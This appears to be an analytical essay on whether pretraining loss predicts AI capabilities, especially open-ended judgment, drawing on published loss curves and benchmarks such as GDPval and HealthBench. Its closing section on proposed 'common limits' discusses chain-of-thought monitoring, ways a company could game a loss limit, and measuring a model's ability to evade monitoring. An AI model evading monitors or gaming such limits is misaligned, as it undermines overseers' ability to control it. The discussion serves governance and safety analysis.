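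A lower loss also means better compression. A program can store a file using a model's predictions, with very few bits for tokens the model gave high probability and many for tokens it gave low probability. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 and 137 at 0.76. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of AI development mostly harness intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data. This is close to the source claim, though he is writing about intelligence in general and not about judgment.

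The loss can't fall to zero, because some tokens are arbitrary choices, like the name a programmer picks for a variable. Nobody knows how low it can go. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the loss that any model could remove, but if the floor is 0.30, it removed about a quarter. The same drop in loss could therefore be a much bigger achievement near the floor than far above it, so a straight line on a loss chart may not mean steady progress.

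### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some of the company's staff thought Orion was better at language tasks but not reliably better at others, such as coding. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His comment got a lot of attention because few researchers had done more to promote scaling. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

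Sutskever gave a reason in a December talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Chips, algorithms and data centres keep improving, but the supply of text isn't growing, since "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. Earlier in 2024, Villalobos and colleagues had estimated that the stock of usable public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. That stock is about 55 times the amount of text in Olmo 3's pretraining.

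A shortage of text matters because larger models need more text. Qi and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 1 billion only when both had enough general text. If the same holds at the largest sizes, a company that has run out of new text would gain little from training a bigger model, however many chips it owns.

McLaughlin's essay on reasoning models came out in the same month as the Orion reports, and many people in the industry shared its view that companies were giving up on larger models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a mixed reception. By then, most of the attention had moved to reinforcement learning. But Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls saying repeatedly in 2025 that pretraining hadn't plateaued and was merely boring.

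The evidence for the slowdown was thin. Reporters relied on unnamed employees, who were comparing one model with their hopes for it. A disappointing run could mean that text was running out, or that a company had made mistakes in a large, difficult engineering project. The reports also neither consistently supported nor contradicted the hypothesis that judgment comes from pretraining. If Orion really was better at language than at code, a larger base model had helped with roughly the tasks that the hypothesis predicts.

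### OpenAI's measurements

Pachocki published the losses on 22 November 2026. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it kept out of the training text. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026), a German article on the post, lists the main values and the abilities Pachocki associates with each. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The probabilities in the table are calculated from the losses.

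| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical next-token probability | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Usable chains of thought |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 42% | Not stated |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
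| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

According to Pachocki, solutions to long-open problems started to appear one after another in a single Slack thread as soon as OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more field-changing abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So far, lower loss has been a good sign that new abilities were coming, but not of which ones. Of the abilities in the list, only fluent conversation has much to do with open-ended tasks, and it arrived with the oldest model.

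METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the later rate lower the loss by 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

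The single line for 2022 to 2025 averages two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out a year apart according to the release dates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At the line's rate of 0.022 a year, the total decline over almost four years is less than 0.09, so nearly all of the decline before 2026 happened in the first year. The 2026 rate is about seven times the 2022 to 2025 average, but only about twice the rate of that first year.

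Mowshowitz (2026) reads the chart the same way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, differed little. The exception is GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than the models around it and about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

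This suggests that the 2024 reports of a slowdown were right about OpenAI but wrong about the future of pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have such similar losses that they probably share the same base model, or nearly the same one. A company that releases new products on an old base model will have a flat loss curve whether or not it could have trained a better one, so the flat stretch doesn't show that OpenAI kept training new base models without improvement.

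### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reservations

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded with his company's figures on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots the loss from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. The lowest point is the most capable system in use inside the company, which the public can't use. The loss falls over time, as OpenAI's does. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

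Anthropic's models also improved for a period while their loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have almost the same loss. But they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation about using it to decide when companies should pause, as Pachocki had proposed, is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, but on the same index they score 127, 142.5 and 149, according to Faisal. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Pachocki had conceded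 the same weakness, since a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, 10 points above GPT-4o. That seems a fair gain from a better base model, but reinforcement learning took o3 22 points above GPT-4o without one. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. According to KIberblick's article, Google DeepMind researchers showed in January 2026 that lower perplexity doesn't always mean a better model.

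These figures count against the view that all of a model's ability comes from pretraining. They count much less against the source claim, which is only about judgment, because the index draws mostly on tests with answer keys, and those test skills that a checker can train. Someone who believes that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does nothing for advice or essays would expect o3 to beat GPT-4.5 on such an index and could still expect GPT-4.5 to write better letters.

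Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time. OpenAI's pretraining loss had been nearly flat for a year by then, so general ability improved faster during the years when pretraining, at least at OpenAI, contributed the least.

### Code, a small test set and a new tokenizer

People raised three main objections to the test behind OpenAI's chart. The test consists of OpenAI's own code, it is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

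The philosopher Toby Ord raised the objection about code. Companies have put more and more code into their pretraining text, so a newer model may predict code better because it was trained on more of it. The steep fall in 2026 could then reflect a change in OpenAI's pretraining text. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspected the shape of the chart was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

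Mowshowitz also notes OpenAI's admission that it had only a small amount of held-out data. This probably affects the measured trend less than what we can conclude from it. OpenAI tested every model on the same data, so an unusually difficult file would have raised all of their losses and changed the differences between them less. But a small sample of one company's code is weak evidence of how well the models predict other programmers' code, let alone other kinds of writing.

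A change of tokenizer could have hidden some progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with roughly 200,000. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Suppose a file that made 1,000 tokens before now makes 950. A model that predicts the file exactly as well as GPT-4 did has the same total loss, 910, but its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. If the new tokenizer shortened OpenAI's code by that much and the company didn't correct for it, the nearly unchanged loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could hide an improvement of up to a few hundredths. This wouldn't explain why GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss, since they presumably share a tokenizer.

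Dividing a model's total loss by the length of the text in bytes avoids the tokenizer problem, because that length is the same for every model. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and also tests whether it matters that the text is code. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model on three mixtures of text: code, web pages, and miscellaneous data. All the text dated from after the models' training, so none of them could have memorised it.

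The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and switching from one to another hardly changed the results. Ivanov concludes that OpenAI's choice of code doesn't matter much. Losses on individual datasets within each mixture also correlated, but not always as strongly.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection about code. When models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, the larger ones will predict almost any text better, and that alone would produce a strong correlation. Ord's worry was about a company that changes its mixture of text from one model to the next. Two models of similar size, one with far more code in its pretraining data, could differ a lot on code and hardly at all on web pages, and this would barely affect a correlation across 19 models of many sizes.

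Ivanov's main question was how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. It predicts that a model released a year later than another with the same loss will score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same era.

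So roughly half of the progress of open-weight models would have happened without any fall in loss. The release date in the formula stands in for everything other than loss that improved over time, including reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and perhaps tuning to the benchmarks. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also might not hold if pretraining stopped, since companies would then put all their effort into these other improvements.

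### Loss on code and judgment

Even a perfect measurement of code loss gives little direct evidence about a model's judgment. The tokens that are hard to predict in a codebase depend on how the program works and what its authors call things, while those in a condolence letter depend on what the dead person was like and what the reader can bear to hear. A company could lower its loss on code for years by collecting more code, and its models' condolence letters might not change.

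Ivanov's correlation makes this less likely, because web pages contain plenty of advice, reviews and obituaries. If loss on web text has fallen along with loss on code, models have probably become better at predicting these. But a loss curve doesn't show how much of the improvement is in imitating the best writers and how much is in imitating clumsy ones, who are more common.

The link between loss and ability is well established only for skills that can be scored against an answer key. Across 31 public models from many organisations, the average score on 12 benchmarks rises almost linearly as the models compress text better, but those benchmarks cover knowledge, common sense, code and mathematics. Nobody has published an equivalent study for essays, comparing many base models' loss on good prose with skilled readers' judgments of those models' essays.

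### What drove the gains

A base model's loss can fall because the developer used more computation or because it made better use of the same amount. The claim that judgment comes from pretraining is usually about scale, so it matters which one caused the gains. Raschka wanted a version of OpenAI's chart with computation on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

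GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much scale alone lowers loss. It used ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4, by Karpathy's account, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. If each further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, reaching 0.76 would take more than three of them, or well over a thousand times GPT-4.5's computation. OpenAI can't have scaled up that much in under two years, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than scale.

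Anthropic's disclosures are consistent with this. According to Faisal, Kaplan repeated a statement by another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates had been far higher. The company's pretraining loss was falling mainly because its methods were improving.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to find out which methods matter. They chose a typical open training recipe and a typical public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in the design of the network and the algorithm that adjusts it. The text collections start with about 9 billion tokens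 of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and end with filtered scrapes of the whole web.

They compared these models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because a model's loss on a test text depends partly on how much that text resembles its training text. A model trained on 2025 text needed a twelfth of the computation to reach the same score as one trained on 2019 text. Six years of better recipes cut the computation by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, or close to a doubling of efficiency every year.

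Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models themselves hardly mattered. Their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic mentioned. Much of the work on models made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory, and small runs don't need that help. Better text may also matter less for large models, because junk uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can learn from all the text and still separate out the useful part.

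The standards developers use to select better text may also miss what matters for judgment. Some developers train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's performance, and keep those. If they measure performance with multiple-choice questions, the classifier isn't trained to keep a good short story or a thoughtful letter from an advice column. The text could improve every year by this standard and still contain less of what a model needs to learn to write well. Patel and Han didn't test this, and their benchmarks couldn't have detected it.

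Magic, a startup that builds coding models, has published the most striking efficiency figures, though they are the company's claims about its own product. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best open-weight models, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for about half a million dollars. A run ten times larger beat every open base model it was compared with. Magic attributes the gains to dozens of changes to the network, training algorithm, objective and training text, and says their effects multiply.

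Magic chose the tests, and some of the text came from its own codebase and from startups whose code it had bought. It also couldn't compare itself with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because their base models aren't available. But it removed test documents that overlapped with its training text and asked another company, Fireworks, to check the scores of the open models. The size of the claimed gain is also plausible, given that Patel and Han found a factor of 44 in public methods alone.

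Magic's results also show that making runs larger without changing the recipe lowers the loss only a little. Four runs, each about ten times the size of the one before, had losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte on private code. The first two increases each lowered the loss by about 9 or 10%, and the last by 4%. Better methods had the same effect as nearly two of these tenfold increases.

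The gains also varied widely by subject. To match DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's recipe needed 120 times less computation on new computer science papers, 29 times less on physics papers and 21 times less on mathematics papers. Magic wants a model that writes code and does AI research, so it gave less priority to subjects such as local news, law and facts about well-known people. This is an example of what Ord was worried about, since one developer's choices made its gain in computer science about six times its gain in mathematics. A company that steers its pretraining towards code may gain much less on the kinds of text that teach a model about people.

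### Whether the pace of 2026 will last

The limited supply of text hasn't stopped pretraining from improving, but it remains a concern. Patel and Han point out that if better text has been the main source of progress, progress will stall once developers have filtered the available text as well as they can, unless text written by models can make up the difference. Companies already use a lot of model-written text, but nobody outside them knows how well it works.

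The sudden improvement in 2026 may also have been a one-off. gw, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the break in METR's chart matches what people already knew about OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, then used the computing power it had built up to apply two years of delayed improvements in a few large runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

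If that is right, the fall in loss would slow down again once OpenAI had used up its backlog, so the long-run rate is more informative than the 2026 rate. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026, the loss fell by about 0.15, or about 0.04 a year, which is half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The alternative explanation is that AI is speeding up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, has noted that many past improvements in text collections are the kind that an automated researcher could find by training a small model on each version and keeping the best. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Both explanations fit a steep fall in 2026 and differ only in what they imply about later years.

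The pace could also depend on companies' decisions. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself, according to Faisal. A gap in a future loss curve might therefore mean that a company chose to wait.

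## Whether open-ended skills stalled while pretraining was flat

OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, while the company did far more reinforcement learning. If the stall claim is true, its models should have been about equally good at giving advice and doing professional work throughout those years, then improved in 2026 when the loss began to fall quickly.

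OpenAI had practical reasons not to move to larger base models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training, and post-training a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much computation for experiments. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* adds that a company can serve a large model cheaply only if a group of tightly connected chips has enough memory to hold it. Nvidia's older servers have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes per group, and its newer ones have 14 to 20. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep a smaller model as its flagship until it had enough of the newer servers, in mid to late 2026.

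Neither reason implies that pretraining had run out of gains, but because of them OpenAI improved its products almost entirely through post-training. The period is therefore a fairly good test of the stall claim. The test works best for OpenAI's own models, because companies measure loss in different units.

### Health advice

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics, lists of criteria that a good reply should meet. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (August 2025) reports that the best models' average score doubled within a year. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat at the time, and giving health advice is an open-ended task, so this result is evidence against the claim that open-ended skills stalled.

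The survey also reports that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored higher than GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost. Price is only a rough guide to size, but a model that cheap is almost certainly much smaller than GPT-4o, so its base model probably predicts text less well. It may have been trained on replies from a larger model, which would still have needed pretraining. Even so, a user could get better health advice from a smaller model a year later.

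Rubrics make the task easier to check than it sounds. If someone writes that their father has chest pain, a reply might earn credit for telling them to call an ambulance and for asking how long the pain has lasted. A model can learn to cover such points without getting better at calming a frightened person. Consistent with this, the models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information, according to the survey, and their worst-case scores were a third lower. Noticing what a patient has left out probably takes more judgment than the rest of the reply, so the doubling likely overstates the gain in judgment.

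Training on rubrics is one obvious explanation for the rise. Motwani and colleagues raised a small model's HealthBench score by 14.6% by using rubrics as a reward, without any more pretraining. Reasoning training may also have helped. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art performance in writing and health as well as in coding and mathematics. A product announcement is weak evidence of quality, but this one suggests that OpenAI was no longer aiming only at subjects with answer keys.

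### Professional work judged blind

People grade the work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025), so its scores don't depend on a judge model. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and an expert's finished work. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

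For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good as the human expert's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6%. OpenAI made the test, and its own models did not come first, which makes it less likely that the company designed the test around them.

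In tests of GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, OpenAI's best models improved roughly linearly over time. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, so better pretraining, at least as OpenAI measures it, can't explain the improvement from one to the other. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that open-ended skills stalled, because experts graded realistic work blind and the results cover a period when pretraining was flat.

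The improvement came partly from the checkable parts of the work, as a defender of the claim could argue. The graders considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly, though Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. A model can produce better work by calculating more accurately, without having better taste.

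The tasks also leave out some of the hardest judgment. Each request contains the full context, whereas in most jobs someone first has to work out what the client needs. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. The test excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. A model could approach parity on GDPval and still be poor at deciding which of two badly described problems matters more.

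Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both did better professional work at higher effort. Developers train models to reason at length largely with checkable rewards, so this is some evidence that those rewards contributed to skill at such work. But the extra reasoning might only have caught errors. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and look at its finished files as images raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. It also raised the share of runs in which the model inspected its files this way from 15% to 97%, and serious formatting errors in slides fell from 86% to 64%. Diligence accounts for some of the difference between good and bad work, and post-training can probably teach it without adding much taste.

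The grading is noisy despite its careful design, and two experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. These problems make the models harder to compare, but they can't easily produce a steady rise across several OpenAI models.

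Defenders sometimes answer that rubrics and reward models also improved in these years, so checkable rewards may not have caused the rise. This helps the transfer claim but not the stall claim, which covers every kind of post-training.

### Forecasts of uncertain events

A probability forecast is partly open-ended and partly checkable. To estimate the chance that a government will fall by June, a forecaster has to weigh conflicting evidence, and reasonable experts will give different numbers. In June the outcome is known, and a program can score every forecast.

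The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 if it happens and 0.90 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a model with broad knowledge but poorly calibrated confidence will do badly.

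*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly renewed set of 1,000 questions. Every question is about an event that has not happened when the model answers, so no model can have read the answer in pretraining. Expert forecasters and members of the general public also answered a random 200 of the questions, and a public leaderboard compares people and systems.

Forecasting is a good test for comparing GPT-4.5, which has the better base model, with o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. Someone who accepts the source claim should expect GPT-4.5 to forecast better, because broad knowledge and a feel for how events usually go would help most, while someone who thinks reasoning transfers should expect o3 to win. Either result would be more informative than the mathematics scores, where the winner was clear in advance.

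Two features of the test could distort the comparison. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a rival forecasting system, argues that good search is probably the most important part of forecasting. If so, a model with better access to news could beat one with better judgment. The report also criticises some of the questions, such as those about professional chess players' ratings, which a program could answer fairly well by extending the recent trend. Many of the other questions come from public prediction markets, and a model that sees the current price can repeat it.

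Forecasting is also unusual because developers can train on it directly. They can take settled questions about events later than the model's pretraining text and base the reward on the Brier score. Forecasting could therefore improve through checkable rewards alone, without transfer from other tasks. That improvement would still count against the claim that open-ended skills stalled, but it wouldn't imply that the model had become better at giving advice.

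### The sharp rise in freelance work

The stall claim also predicts a rise in 2026, and scores on the Remote Labor Index did rise that year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled 240 real projects in fields including product design, architecture, game development and animation, mostly from people who work through the freelance site Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can use software and files by itself, gets the client's brief and has to deliver finished work.

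Trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

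Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project with a detailed rubric, but gave this up because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They instead asked evaluators for an overall verdict, as reviewers give on papers and grant applications. The index therefore probably comes closer than HealthBench to measuring taste, though it contains less prose, and much of the work must also meet plain requirements such as the right dimensions or a file that opens.

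The size of the jump is misleading because a project passes or fails as a whole. Suppose a typical project has 20 parts and a client rejects it if any one is bad. An agent that does each part well 83% of the time passes on about 2.5% of projects. At 96%, it passes on about 44%. So a fairly steady improvement in each part could look like a sudden breakthrough. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that newer agents steadily beat older ones in direct comparisons, even though almost all of them failed against the human standard. The index therefore can't show whether these skills were flat before October 2025.

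The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grading was reliable, because two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. Agreement will be a better check on the grading now that agents pass many projects.

Better pretraining could explain the rise, but so could more reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought or better software for running agents. The scores of individual models don't show which explanation is right. Reviewers thought GPT-6 Astra was a very large model and praised its judgment, yet it scored about the same as Opus 5.5 and half as much as Fable 5.2.

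The timing of each company's progress points towards reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid to late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents speeding up AI research, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's earlier one, when agents were much worse. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic expanded its reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did. nostalgebraist admits the data are sparse, but if this is right, Claude's better results in 2026 may owe a lot to post-training.

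By OpenAI's own figures, its models' loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but two broad measures of ability, one of them Epoch's index, did not speed up to match. Techkoll's Swedish-language article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens. If the newer models gain less from a long chain of thought than the older ones did, that could hide part of the improvement in their base models. METR says its note on the hypothesis was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Whatever the explanation, a large improvement in pretraining did not produce an equally large jump even in skills that have answer keys.

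The rise in 2026 might still be real in areas that these indices barely cover. The programmer and blogger Willison thinks models from the second half of the year are much better than their predecessors at creative design. When people ask for an illustration, the models write code that draws it, and the result is sometimes beautiful. This is one experienced user's impression, and it doesn't show whether the improvement came from pretraining or post-training.

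### Prose and interpretation

The stall claim is most often about essays and interpretations, for which the evidence over time is weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues used expert readers and unlabelled passages, but their study covers models from only one period. Chatbot Arena has collected blind votes on creative writing for years, but anyone who visits the site can vote. General readers agree so little about prose that a modest literary improvement could easily not show up in these votes.

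GDPval's design would suit prose. Researchers could commission a few hundred stories, letters and interpretations from good writers, then ask expert readers to compare each new model's attempts with them. Because the human pieces don't change, win rates from 2024 and 2026 would be comparable. Detecting a rise in win rate from 50% to 55% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,600 independent comparisons per model, which is feasible, since Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgments. The test would become less useful once models won nearly every time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that GDPval could then replace its human baseline with strong models.

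Writing improved with GPT-5 and got worse with GPT-5.2, which is mixed evidence on whether open-ended skills stalled. If the base models barely changed, as Mowshowitz infers from the loss chart, post-training must have caused most of both changes.

But there was little net progress in writing, since Altman was still promising in January 2026 to beat GPT-4.5. Neglect may explain that as well as weak pretraining does. Even so, it is the best evidence that open-ended skills stalled, and writing is where a stall always seemed most likely.

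### Running out of text

The flat years at OpenAI ended, so they can't show what would happen to open-ended skills if pretraining gains stopped for good. That could happen if developers run out of new text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied the extreme case of fixed text and unlimited computation.

The obvious responses are to train on the same text many times and to build a larger model. Both eventually fail, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues found that much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, largely prevents this. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and followed a power law of the general form

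L(N) = L∞ + c · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, c and α are constants, and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that text. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in size would halve the distance to L∞. A model 0.10 above that floor would improve by 0.05, then 0.025, then about 0.013, at ten times the size each time.

A shortage of text would gradually slow progress from pretraining, as long as companies could pay for larger models. People may then argue for years about whether pretraining has stalled, as they did in 2024. If the stall claim is right, advice and essays should improve more slowly over the same period, rather than stop improving on a particular date.

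### The proposal to limit loss

Companies could also choose to stop. When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

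Pachocki did not give a figure for the first limit, but 0.70 is a natural example because he expects the next group of new abilities to begin there. OpenAI is now at 0.76 and would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate of improvement, or in about 2.7 years at the average rate from 2022 to 2025.

The proposal relies on Pachocki's view, similar to the stall claim, that new abilities come mainly from better compression. If he is right, holding loss steady would prevent most new abilities and give safety researchers time. But a limit on loss would miss any large improvements that post-training produced on an unchanged base model, and most objections to the proposal are about this.

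Kaplan objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. Kaplan also expects companies under a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims that people don't want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial settings in which a model practises and earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

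The limit would also be easy to evade. Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter, which makes its loss infinite, since loss is the negative log of probability. The model could still be extremely capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, worries about subtler versions, in which a company makes its model's loss slightly worse in ways that hardly affect useful abilities.

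Davidmanheim's own objection is that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's does, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed token limit than equally good OpenAI models. OpenAI employees replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for.

Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computation that companies use, or make them wait before they release a model, than limit loss. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while a limit on loss was in force, and loss would then drop suddenly when the limit ended. Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same concern. Kaplan suggests measuring loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

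A limit on pretraining loss would come close to the experiment that critics of the stall claim want, because pretraining gains would stop at several companies at once while post-training stayed well funded. Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of the result for skills with answer keys. Open-weight models with the same loss still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did, and he infers that a limit would at most halve the pace of progress if the estimate carries over to the leading companies. The estimate doesn't cover open-ended skills. Progress on those might slow more because the rewards are worse, or less because developers have so far put less effort into them.

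### What each side should expect within a year

Defenders of the stall claim rarely say how soon a stall should begin. GDPval results contradict the simplest version, in which skills stop improving as soon as pretraining does. A more careful version holds that post-training draws out what the base model has learned, and that the amount it can draw out is limited. On this version, the gains from 2024 to 2025 were easier to get than later ones would be.

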